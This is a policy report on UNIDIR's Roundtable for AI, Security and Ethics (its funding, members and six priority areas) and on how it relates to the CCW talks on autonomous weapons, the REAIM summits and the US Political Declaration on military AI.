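# UNIDIR's Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE) and the UN and intergovernmental processes on military AI

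## What RAISE is and how it works

The Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE) is an international discussion forum on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in security and defence. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), based in Geneva, launched it in March 2024 in partnership with Microsoft. Its members are researchers, company staff and officials, some from countries that regard each other as military rivals. They compare views and make non-binding recommendations to governments and companies, but do not negotiate agreements.

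Governments also address military AI through four other initiatives. A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) has met in Geneva since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) brought governments together with companies and researchers in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026. The United States issued a Political Declaration on military AI and autonomy in November 2023, which other governments can endorse. The UN General Assembly began its own process with resolution 79/239 in late 2024, which led to three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes the existing initiatives as a patchwork that the June exchanges might bring together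 in one forum, though with difficulty.

### Weapons, votes and legal force

An autonomous weapon is usually understood as one that, once somebody has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action, but states have no agreed definition. Most military AI is software for other tasks, such as planning supply routes, sorting surveillance images or suggesting targets to an officer who then decides whether to strike. A bad suggestion can still get people killed, but a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover the software that made it. Until recently multilateral talks covered only autonomous weapons, which UNIDIR's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications* (2025) calls "an important yet narrow field of application". The GGE still covers only these weapons, while the other three processes and RAISE cover military AI as a whole.

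The processes also differ in how they reach decisions. The CCW works by consensus, so any participating state can block a text. The General Assembly votes, first in its First Committee, which handles disarmament, and then in the full Assembly, so a handful of opponents cannot block a text that most states support. Consensus tends to produce thin texts, or none, but the major military powers have at least accepted any text that is adopted. A vote can produce a stronger text, but the countries with the largest AI programmes may have opposed it and may ignore it.

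A treaty creates legal duties for the states that join it. A General Assembly resolution on a subject like military AI is a recommendation to states, but it can also start work within the UN, for instance by asking the Secretary-General for a report or convening a meeting. A political declaration is a public promise, and a government that breaks it may be embarrassed but has not broken the law. Military AI is already subject to international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in armed conflict, which applies to every weapon an army uses.

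### UNIDIR and its money

UNIDIR dates from 1980. It is part of the UN but independent of the Secretariat. In a session transcribed in Digital Watch's *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation* (2025), UNIDIR researcher Yasmin Afina compared the institute to a think tank within the UN system. UNIDIR depends almost entirely on donations. According to its *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026), 44 donors contributed in 2025, and revenue was $12.7 million, down from $14.3 million the year before. The UN's regular budget supplied about $786,000, which pays for the director, one executive officer, quarterly briefings for diplomats and three events a year.

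Most of the rest comes from governments and the European Union, usually with conditions on its use. Donors tied 44 per cent of their 2025 funding tightly to particular programmes and 49 per cent loosely, leaving 7 per cent unrestricted. All five permanent members of the Security Council contributed. UNIDIR (2025) reported that a US funding freeze early that year immediately affected six staff positions. UNIDIR (2024) had already warned the General Assembly that unstable funding and the decline in unrestricted money threatened the autonomy of its research.

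Microsoft was donating to UNIDIR before RAISE existed. It gave $200,000 in 2023, $215,000 in 2024, $250,000 in 2025 and $30,000 in the first quarter of 2026. The 2025 donation was about 2 per cent of UNIDIR's revenue and more than France, the United States, Russia or China gave that year. No other company appears among the 2025 donors.

The Security and Technology Programme, which runs RAISE, had 20.5 of UNIDIR's 77 posts in 2025. If spending was proportional to headcount, which is a crude assumption, the programme cost around $3.6 million. Microsoft's contribution would have covered about 7 per cent of that if all of it went to the programme, a larger share than it covered of UNIDIR's budget as a whole.

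### From Bellagio to the public events

The first roundtable took place in March 2024 at the Bellagio Center in Italy. Participants came mainly from industry and research, but UNIDIR also included a few government representatives with that year's REAIM summit in mind (UNIDIR, 2024). The participants' tasks were to review how armed forces and security agencies use AI and to pick subjects on which RAISE could develop guidance. They chose six, and much of RAISE's work since then has been organised around them. The meeting concentrated on military uses because diplomacy on these was moving fastest, though UNIDIR wants RAISE to extend gradually to national, environmental and human security.

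RAISE met again in Seoul on 4–6 September 2024, a few days before the REAIM summit opened there. The agenda in UNIDIR's *The Second Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE)* (2024) was to analyse current approaches to AI in defence, apply the six themes to actual security settings, and draw up a work plan for the following months. UNIDIR and Microsoft then co-hosted a session on the six themes at the summit.

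After Seoul, UNIDIR took RAISE to larger public events, including a lunchtime meeting at UN headquarters on 24 October 2024, during the First Committee's annual session. According to UNIDIR's *The roundtable for AI, security and ethics* (2024), the speakers included Michael Karimian of Microsoft, an AI specialist from Kenya's defence ministry and a Dutch diplomat. UNIDIR also holds its annual Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics as part of RAISE. The roundtable and the conference are not clearly distinct, and the United Nations' programme record for the 2025 conference is titled *Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence Security and Ethics (RAISE)* (2025).

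A workshop at the Internet Governance Forum, a UN-convened meeting on internet policy, gives some idea of how RAISE discussions go. RAISE organised it in June 2025 with Microsoft, Kenya's defence ministry, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, according to the Forum's *Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation* (2025). Alexi Drew of the ICRC argued that developers must build legal requirements into a system from the design stage, because a system that passes its tests in one setting may fail in another and its users may not understand its limits. Karimian argued that companies can spot risks early and have a responsibility to keep their products out of human rights abuses. Bagus Jatmiko, an Indonesian naval officer, worried that a commander under pressure will accept an AI system's answer because it confirms what he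 already believes. An Egyptian supreme court judge asked who answers for the harm when the technology companies are in rich countries and the people affected are in poor ones. The panel answered that everyone shares responsibility, which left the judge's question largely unresolved.

### Who the members are

UNIDIR's *RAISE* page lists 26 members. The table groups them by employer. One member, who has posts at both a Japanese defence foundation and Fujitsu's defence business, is counted as a company member.

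| Type of employer | Listed members | Employers include |
|---|---|---|
| Universities, think tanks and research institutes | 13 | Tsinghua University, Diplomatic Academy of Russia, Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Lab |
| Companies | 6 | Microsoft (two members), Hitachi America, Fujitsu, Advai, Cassi AI |
| International bodies | 4 | UNIDIR (two members), the UN human rights office, the ICRC |
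| Government ministries | 2 | Dutch foreign ministry, Kenyan defence ministry |
| Independent | 1 | None |

Of the 21 members with a national employer, five work for American institutions, four for British ones and two for Chinese ones (Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences). Russia, Japan, India, Pakistan, Israel, Singapore, the Netherlands, Kenya, South Africa and Ecuador have one each. Few forums on military technology bring together Russian, Chinese and American specialists, or Indian and Pakistani ones, and this breadth is the best evidence for UNIDIR's description of RAISE as cross-regional. Still, nine of the 21 work for institutions from two allied countries.

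The two ministries are not the only government bodies with staff on the public list. One member works for the Diplomatic Academy, which belongs to Russia's foreign ministry, and another works for the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, which belongs to the US Defense Department. Nobody on the list works for Stop Killer Robots, the coalition seeking a treaty against autonomous weapons, or for a similar campaign group. Microsoft is the only big American AI developer represented.

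The list is incomplete because some members have asked UNIDIR not to name them. UNIDIR also states that participation implies no position on security and defence. An official can therefore attend without committing a government, which probably makes it easier for people from rival states to come. It also means that a Russian or Chinese member's presence on the list is no evidence that their government supports anything RAISE produces.

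### The six priority areas

RAISE's main written product is the policy brief *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, from September 2024. In it, Afina and Persi Paoli (2024) make recommendations on each of the six themes from Bellagio. Both work at UNIDIR, where Giacomo Persi Paoli then headed the Security and Technology Programme. The brief builds on the members' discussion, but the views in it are formally theirs alone, and the RAISE members did not adopt it.

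Building a knowledge base comes first because governments use words such as "autonomy" and "control" differently. The GGE spent part of its early years stuck on definitions. Afina and Persi Paoli think universal definitions are unattainable. They propose a "living" lexicon that records how each state uses the terms and is updated as usage changes, along with a similar taxonomy of risks, harms and concerns. UNIDIR would then compare the entries to find where states already agree and where agreement is unlikely.

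Afina and Persi Paoli separate trust among states from trust in the technology and trust in the people who build, buy and command it. Their most concrete proposal for building trust is that states publish their interpretations of how international law applies to military AI, and that specialists then turn the legal requirements into technical ones that engineers can design and test against. The existing duty to review new weapons shows why this is hard. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the states that are party to it to check whether a new weapon would break the law. A system that changes after this review may behave differently, so Afina and Persi Paoli suggest repeating the review throughout the system's life.

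The theme of the human element starts from the phrase "meaningful human control", which diplomats often use but have never agreed how to define. The main recommendation is to study where people influence a system, from interface design to operator training, and to conduct a legal study of how much human oversight particular uses, such as targeting, require. Another recommendation is to create a global network of scientists to develop affordable technical safeguards, with RAISE as a possible place to start it.

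Data practices matter because a system may learn from examples that don't fit the place where an army uses it. Carrying a gun means different things in different cultures, so a system trained on data from one region could wrongly mark people in another as possible fighters. Afina and Persi Paoli recommend first studying current practice, then setting verifiable standards for where military data come from and how developers collect, process and store them.

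Life cycle management covers a system from development to disposal. The paper recommends guidelines for procurement, when a defence ministry can still refuse to buy. It also gives unusual attention to the end of a system's life. An army might sell an old system to a buyer who knows little about its past use, and the system might then behave unpredictably in its new setting.

The last and most loosely defined area, destabilization, covers arms races, the spread of AI tools to malicious groups, disinformation and attacks on infrastructure. The paper concedes that there is no agreement on what drives AI-related instability. It calls for norms of responsible behaviour for states and other actors, with consequences for violations. The norms could be voluntary or, "should there be appetite", take the form of a treaty. The paper leaves this choice open, and it is the question that most divides governments.

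Many of the recommendations do not specify who should act or by when. The knowledge base is the exception, because the brief commits UNIDIR itself to producing the lexicon and the taxonomy. In June 2026, 21 months later, the lexicon was still to come. UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026), by Persi Paoli, lists an AI security lexicon as a future output of the institute's new Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security. It does not list the taxonomy among the Centre's planned outputs.

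UNIDIR has meanwhile published a good deal on related subjects. UNIDIR (2026) lists work on decommissioning, draft guidelines for national strategies and a voluntary framework for industry, but presents these as part of its broader AI research. Some of that work overlaps with the six areas, especially decommissioning, but the overlap alone does not show that it came from RAISE. The new Centre makes it even harder to tell which work belongs to RAISE. UNIDIR calls the Centre the umbrella for all its work on AI and security, and the Centre's page describes an advisory council and an open forum of governments, companies and researchers without explaining how RAISE relates to either.

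### Can it be neutral?

UNIDIR calls RAISE "the neutral, trusted and independent platform" for discussion of AI in security and defence. Microsoft helped to found RAISE, helps to pay for it and has co-hosted its events, and two of the 26 listed members are from the company. Microsoft also sells software and cloud computing to armed forces, including those of the United States. Rules on procurement, testing or data, the subjects of the 2024 brief, could affect what Microsoft sells and at what cost.

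UNIDIR has a strong case for including companies. Private firms do much of the research and hold much of the expertise, so governments that write rules without them risk writing rules that nobody can apply. UN News' *AI’s ‘Oppenheimer moment’* (2025) reported that Gosia Loj, then co-deputy head of the Security and Technology Programme, called their involvement from the outset "absolutely indispensable". This argument supports inviting Microsoft, but it does not explain why a company with an interest in the outcome should also be a partner and funder, since a forum could draw on a company's expertise without taking its money.

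The brief shows no obvious bias towards its sponsor. Afina and Persi Paoli recommend monitoring and enforcement of compliance, human rights assessments and consequences for irresponsible conduct, none of which favours a technology supplier. A sceptic could point to passages where they stress incentives for companies, warn against "exaggerated fears" when states draw red lines, and note that taking part can raise shareholders' trust in a firm. These positions are defensible, and a researcher with no corporate funding might also hold them, so the text alone cannot show whether the sponsor influenced it. Such influence would be more likely to show in which subjects a forum never takes up.

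The Republic of Korea, like Microsoft, is a funder with a stake. The brief lists both as supporters of RAISE, and UNIDIR prepared it for the REAIM summit that Korea was about to host. Korea is also one of eight governments that help fund the Security and Technology Programme as a whole. In its defence, UNIDIR can point to this mix of donors, the disclosure of each donor's annual total, and guiding principles for dealing with private and other non-state funders.

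Funding is likely to remain a problem. According to the Digital Watch summary of the June 2025 workshop, RAISE member Jingjie He of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences raised the funding difficulties of platforms like RAISE. UNIDIR expects to spend $4.2 million more than it receives in 2027, and it states in *Funding and support* that it actively seeks private money. In its *Call for financial contributions* (2026), UNIDIR offered to display donors' logos on the 2026 conference's webpage.

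RAISE's budget would be the most useful figure for judging how far the forum depends on Microsoft, but UNIDIR's accounts give only a single annual total for each donor and do not divide it by project. If Microsoft pays for most of RAISE, its 2 per cent share of the institute's revenue badly understates that dependence. If Korea and the other governments pay most of the cost, RAISE could probably continue without Microsoft, even though the company is a prominent partner.

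## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and since 2017 in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The group is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with 128 member states and five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is the usual example of states banning a weapon before anyone had used it. Many governments want a sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons, while these are still fairly rare. The United States and Russia, among others, see no need for new legal limits.

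### The mandate and the rolling text

In November 2023 the CCW's members gave the group until 2026 to agree by consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument", without specifying the kind of instrument. It could be a binding protocol or a political declaration, so governments that wanted a treaty and those that did not could work on the same text. The members hoped for a result by the end of 2025 (United Nations, 2025), but the group took all three years, with 30 days of formal meetings.

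Its chair, the Dutch disarmament ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it as the talks continued. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) has five parts in its 18 December version. Part I describes the weapons. Part II affirms that international humanitarian law applies to them in full and places duties on states and people, since machines cannot hold duties. Part III contains prohibitions and restrictions. Part IV lists precautions to take throughout a weapon's life, such as legal reviews, realistic testing, and measures against biased data and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Part V covers responsibility and the investigation of incidents.

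Part III follows a two-tier design. The first tier prohibits autonomous weapons that no army could use lawfully, and the second restricts all the others. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports growing support for this design. In the December draft, the prohibitions cover weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering, and any use in which the effects of an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. For the remaining weapons, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks that a weapon can make on its own. They should also ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its mission without human intervention, and that it can be shut down in time or disables itself.

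Much of the first tier repeats existing law. The law already bars armies from using inherently indiscriminate weapons, autonomous or not, so a government that opposes a treaty can reasonably ask what the new text would add. Austria answered in September 2026 that without legal clarity each country will interpret the law in its own way. Others want broader prohibitions. The ICRC (2026) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. Under its proposal, other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and not a house that fighters are using.

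### Lethality, identification and human control

The group spent much of 2025 debating a few words, including "lethal" in the description of the weapons. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it because it is in the group's name and mandate. Most states wanted to drop it, arguing that lethality depends on how people use a weapon rather than on the weapon itself, and that the word might exempt systems that injure people or destroy buildings. The ICRC suggested keeping the word but still counting weapons that can be used without killing anyone, and the December draft adopted this in substance.

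States had a similar argument over "identify". A weapon identifies possible targets, selects one and then engages (attacks) it. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the description to require all three steps, partly because they feared it would otherwise include guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that an extra condition could make the group's work too narrow. Bruun and colleagues trace both disputes to each state's interest in which weapons a future instrument would cover. The narrower view prevailed on identification, and the text the group eventually adopted names all three steps.

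The dispute over human control is harder to settle with a drafting compromise. Some states say the law requires "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, while others say the human involvement it requires depends on the circumstances. A drone over a crowded town may need closer supervision than a system that shoots down missiles approaching a ship. In den Bosch proposed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" as a compromise. Most states accepted it, although India and Israel worried that it left unclear whether the control had to extend to design and deployment as well as use.

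States still disagreed on whether the law already requires human control and judgment. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC argued that humanitarian law does so implicitly. The United States regarded control and judgment as useful ways of complying with the law, but not as legal duties. If Austria is right, an army that gives up control is already breaking the law, and a protocol would spell out how. On the American view, a binding text that required control and judgment would impose a new duty on every state that joined it.

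### The report of September 2026

The group held its last two sessions from 2 to 6 March and from 31 August to 4 September 2026. In den Bosch told Reuters during the March session, in an interview carried by ThePrint, that states would be "overtaken by technological developments" if they waited. On the last day of the September session, he proposed stopping the clock so that delegates could keep working into the evening, and they adopted a report by consensus that night.

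Before the adoption, he put on record how the group understood its description of the weapons, according to a transcript published by the United Nations. Whether a system fits the description depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A system falls outside the description if the people planning or carrying out the attack choose the timing and the specific targets, or a specific group of targets such as a particular enemy formation. The description applies if they give the system only a category and it picks targets within that category. By this test, a missile fired at a column of tanks that an officer has spotted would probably be excluded, while a drone sent to look for any tank in a valley would be included.

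The report describes the human role as "control and human judgment". Just before the adoption, Turkey stated that these words set no new legal standard and did not call for constant, direct control. It added that "must" in the text reflects only duties that a state already has. In den Bosch later presented the wording as a requirement for complying with the law. The two sides of the argument about human control therefore accepted the same wording without agreeing on what it means.

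To reach consensus, the group also dropped some of the text's content. In a debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had gone. The ICRC was more specific. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), it found that the group had confirmed general principles of humanitarian law but had not agreed on the substance of prohibitions and limits. The text lacked a widely supported ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably, although the December draft had contained something close to it.

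Even so, most advocates of a treaty wanted to use the report. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the report understated the group's progress but gave "a sufficient foundation for launching negotiations". In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 CCW members that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, though their statement left open whether the result should be binding. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on that basis, 66 of them CCW members.

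### The Review Conference

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 for their Seventh Review Conference, which had to decide what the group would do next. In a paper submitted on 4 November, the United States favoured a non-binding document, arguing that states could apply it at once, without ratification, and revise it as technology changed. It also argued that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians. On 13 November Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a binding protocol, to be negotiated within a year. They wanted states to settle the remaining disagreements in the negotiations instead of in another round of discussions first. A third proposal, for a protocol by 2028, became the main basis for the week's bargaining.

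| Proposal or decision | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six others | New protocol | Draft for the 2027 meeting of CCW members | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal for a protocol by 2028 | New protocol | Draft for the 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided legal nature | Report to the 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

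Russia had welcomed the group's report in September and called the CCW the best forum for the subject, but it saw no convincing case for new prohibitions or restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. It blocked the agenda on the Monday of the conference, and its objections to the rules of procedure led to the cancellation of some formal meetings. The members never adopted the agenda or the rules. By the middle of the week, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, 98 states supported binding rules, a number equal to a large majority of the CCW's membership. But because the CCW decides by consensus, supporters still had to win over the opponents.

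*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group critical of the outcome, and parts of his account rest on what delegates told him about closed meetings. By Thursday evening, the main provisions of the 2028 proposal were all in square brackets, the usual sign of disputed wording. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, which few delegates seemed able to explain. Overnight it became a plain protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. A version from around 2 a.m. would have had states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both phrases were gone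 by 3:30 a.m.

The conference decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" setting out the principles and requirements of humanitarian law that apply to autonomous weapons, and how states should carry them out. The group will also consider whether that law needs codifying or developing. Its report, due in 2028, must recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether CCW members should adopt it as a binding protocol. The next sessions are on 1–5 March and 30 August–3 September 2027. The conference also endorsed the elements from September and added one full-time post to the CCW's small support unit.

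In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she conceded that the glass could look half full or half empty. In the same article, Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International, said states had put the problem off for two more years. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity but thought the overwhelming support for negotiations had sent a strong signal. A diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters, in The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), that the outcome was disappointing "but could have been much worse".

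Nakamitsu has a point about the pace and the task. The new mandate calls for the instrument itself rather than only its elements, and its deadline is three years earlier than the date the United States had proposed for reporting back. The campaigners have the better argument on legal force. The group must adopt its recommendation by consensus, so either Russia or the United States can stop it from recommending a protocol in 2028. They had the same veto under the old mandate, and a promise to negotiate a protocol would not have removed it, but such a promise would have made a non-binding result harder to present as a success.

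### The resolutions in New York

The General Assembly has also passed resolutions on autonomous weapons, sponsored by Austria and a varied group of other states. Resolution 78/241 of 2023 asked the Secretary-General for a report. Resolution 79/62 of 2024 set up two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, which 96 states attended. Governments could use the consultations to raise subjects that the CCW's focus on the law of war tends to leave out, such as police use of autonomous weapons and their spread to armed groups. Resolution 80/57 followed in December 2025, and a fourth text in 2026 called on CCW members to move on to negotiating an instrument.

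In the First Committee, 164 states voted for the 2023 text, 161 for the 2024 text and 156 for the 2025 text, with no more than five against each time. On 29 October 2026 the vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. These totals do not show how many governments would join a treaty, because a vote for a resolution commits a state to very little. Three weeks after the 2026 vote, only about 100 countries backed binding rules in Geneva, although the CCW has far fewer members than the General Assembly.

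The votes show that a treaty process outside the CCW could find enough participants. States took this route for the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, negotiating both outside the UN after choosing not to rely on consensus. In 2025 most governments still preferred the CCW, but Løvold thinks those that are serious about rules will now have to go elsewhere. The main objection is that such a treaty would bind only the states that joined. 日本時事新聞 argues that if China, Russia, North Korea and the United States stayed out, Japan would accept limits that its neighbours' weapons did not have to meet. A treaty could still put pressure on countries outside it, but that may not reassure a government that expects to fight one of them.

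### RAISE's connection to the talks

RAISE's clearest connection to the GGE is their shared subject matter. Afina and Persi Paoli proposed their lexicon with the group's early trouble over definitions in mind, and the September 2026 report partly supports their case. States agreed on only a working description of autonomous weapons, which they can change later, and they still interpret the wording on human control differently. A lexicon could have set out the Austrian and American readings side by side, which might have saved some time, but it could not have changed either government's view of what the law requires.

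The brief's theme of the human element overlaps with the talks even more closely. The brief recommends a legal study of human oversight, which would address the question that "context-appropriate" leaves open. It also recommends repeating legal reviews during a system's life, and the December 2025 draft calls for a review after any modification that significantly affects how a weapon finds and attacks targets. Both the brief and the draft deal with biased data. But these ideas were common among lawyers and researchers by then, and the rolling text cites no sources, so the similarities are not evidence that the group took anything from RAISE.

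Some of the same institutions take part in both RAISE and the Geneva talks. In den Bosch represents the Netherlands, whose foreign ministry has an official among RAISE's listed members, and the ICRC is active in both forums. Ideas could pass from one to the other through these institutions, but the overlap does not show that any did. UNIDIR could also influence the Geneva group through its own research and advice on autonomous weapons, which is separate from RAISE even though UNIDIR runs both. Such influence would not be evidence that RAISE had affected the talks.

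RAISE has little direct connection to the Geneva talks, for good reasons. CCW members had set the Geneva group's mandate four months before RAISE first met, and RAISE covered military AI as a whole, with a brief written for the REAIM summit in Seoul. The Geneva group already heard from military and legal specialists, the ICRC, academics and campaigners. By November 2026 its biggest remaining problem was whether Russia and the United States would accept binding rules, which RAISE's members had no authority to settle because they do not speak for their governments. They may be more useful in 2027, when the group has to turn general principles into practical measures and will need to know what engineers can test.

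## The REAIM summits and the US Political Declaration

RAISE has closer ties to the REAIM summits than to the Geneva talks. The summits share its subject and mix of participants. The Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted the first summit in The Hague in February 2023, where the United States presented its own Political Declaration. South Korea held the second in Seoul on 9–10 September 2024, and Spain held the third in A Coruña on 4–5 February 2026, about five months later than planned.

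### How a summit works

The host government decides whom to invite. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* sets out the programme for the A Coruña summit. The first day was for plenary sessions and side events on the technology, its military uses and its governance. On the second day, ministers were to finalise a political text while everyone else attended further sessions. The summit would close with an announcement of which states had endorsed the text.

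Endorsement creates no legal duty, and none of the three texts includes a system for checking compliance. A government that dislikes a text can decline to endorse it without stopping others from doing so. At A Coruña, 50 of the 85 states did not endorse the text. Producing a text this way is much easier than under the CCW's consensus rule.

The organisers also held five regional consultations before each of the second and third summits. Chile, Costa Rica, Kenya, Singapore and Turkey helped to organise the first round, according to UNIDIR's *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (2024). The 2025 round took place in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) describes an exercise from that round in which participants chose what assurances to demand when buying AI systems and then responded to a fictional incident.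 Participants wanted decision-support systems to display the likely harm to civilians on screen. They also wanted to know how a supplier had defined a figure such as "success rate", since a commander might order a strike based on it.

### From the Call to Action to the Pathways

REAIM's first text, the Call to Action, is mostly a statement of concerns. Its endorsers recognised that a military may fall behind if it adopts AI too slowly and may cause accidental harm if it adopts AI before enough testing. They pledged to work to keep humans responsible and accountable for decisions, and they invited states to write national strategies for responsible military AI.

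The REAIM summit in Seoul produced the more specific Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024). It lists uses that deserve particular attention, including AI-enabled weapons, decision-support systems for combat, and cyber operations. It also affirms the need for appropriate human involvement, including human judgement and control over the use of force. In its most contentious passage, endorsers agreed that it was especially important to keep humans in control of all actions critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons.

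The third text, REAIM's Pathways to Action, is about putting the earlier principles into practice. It says governments should test a system for the particular uses they intend, update their risk assessments as conditions change, and keep records that investigators can follow after an incident. Each government might also appoint a chief responsible AI officer or someone similar. States could share their methods for legal reviews and consider crisis-communication arrangements with each other. Many of these recommendations are qualified by phrases such as "as appropriate" or "where consistent with national security", which give governments wide discretion not to act on them.

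The Pathways contain no passage on nuclear weapons. They also omit two proposals, for a permanent dialogue and a central network of experts, from the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body that the Dutch government set up in 2023. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, attributes these two omissions to governments' reluctance to pay for new institutions.

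| Text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action (The Hague, 2023) | Over 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Blueprint for Action (Seoul, 2024) | Over 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Pathways to Action (A Coruña, 2026) | 35 at the close, 45 later | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The later figure comes from the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). About two thirds of the 45 states are European, four are African and three are Latin American. Poland and the three Baltic states are missing, but all four co-sponsored the UN resolution on military AI adopted two months before the summit, so their absence is unlikely to mean that they oppose international discussion of the subject.

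### Why the United States and China did not sign

Delegates and commentators gave most of the reported reasons for the low support in 2026. Waldersee (2026), in the Reuters report *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, quoted attendees who said that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Afina told Reuters that some governments were also uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits on military AI but fear accepting limits that their adversaries ignore.

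The American refusal fit a wider change of policy. Just Security points to the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which rejected "utopian idealism" and allowed "any lawful use" of AI. The previous administration had been active in the first two summits. Horowitz and Kahn report in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that both the American and Chinese delegations were much smaller in A Coruña than in Seoul.

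China's decision not to endorse the Pathways is harder to explain, because the text dropped the passage on human control of nuclear weapons that had been China's main objection to the Blueprint. The head of its delegation, Li Chijiang, told the summit that weapon systems should always remain under human control and that the UN should play its due role, according to a Chinese foreign ministry summary in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The same article relays the view of Jin Liang, a Beijing Daily reporter, that China found the principles vague, feared they would entrench Western dominance, and wanted to keep its freedom to develop military AI. These are a journalist's suggestions, and they don't fit together well, since principles too vague to matter would not restrict China much.

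The nuclear passage had also troubled several Latin American governments, for almost the opposite reason. They said at the regional consultations that any reference to human control over nuclear weapons might seem to legitimise the weapons. Removing the passage met both objections, but China and many Latin American states still did not endorse the document.

A Coruña was the first REAIM summit whose text neither superpower endorsed. Endorsing a non-binding text commits a government to very little, so the refusals are stronger evidence of the state of cooperation than the earlier endorsements were. They leave the summits dependent on middle-sized powers such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain, which have run them from the start.

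### The Political Declaration

The US Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is more compact than the REAIM texts and more directly concerned with how a defence ministry runs its programmes. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, reproduce its ten measures with a commentary. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon official, had helped to develop them. Governments that endorse the Declaration undertake to:

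- conduct legal reviews or take similar steps to keep their use of AI lawful;
- have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems;
- train users to understand a system's limits and avoid trusting it too readily;
- give each system a well-defined use and test it for that use throughout its life;
- build in safeguards, such as a way to switch off a system that misbehaves.

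Other measures cover documentation, appropriate care and the reduction of unintended bias. Endorsing governments also promise to publish appropriate information about what they have done and to continue meeting. The Declaration contains no prohibitions and covers military AI ranging from weapons to payroll software.

The commentary shows that the drafters carefully limited some of these promises. Developers must make their methods and data transparent only to their own country's defence staff, so foreign governments and campaign groups gain no right to see them. The measure on bias covers only "unintended" bias because an army may want some kinds, such as promotion software that favours officers with language skills. CIGI's *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (2024) reports the more basic criticism that neither the Declaration nor the Call to Action defines "responsible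 AI".

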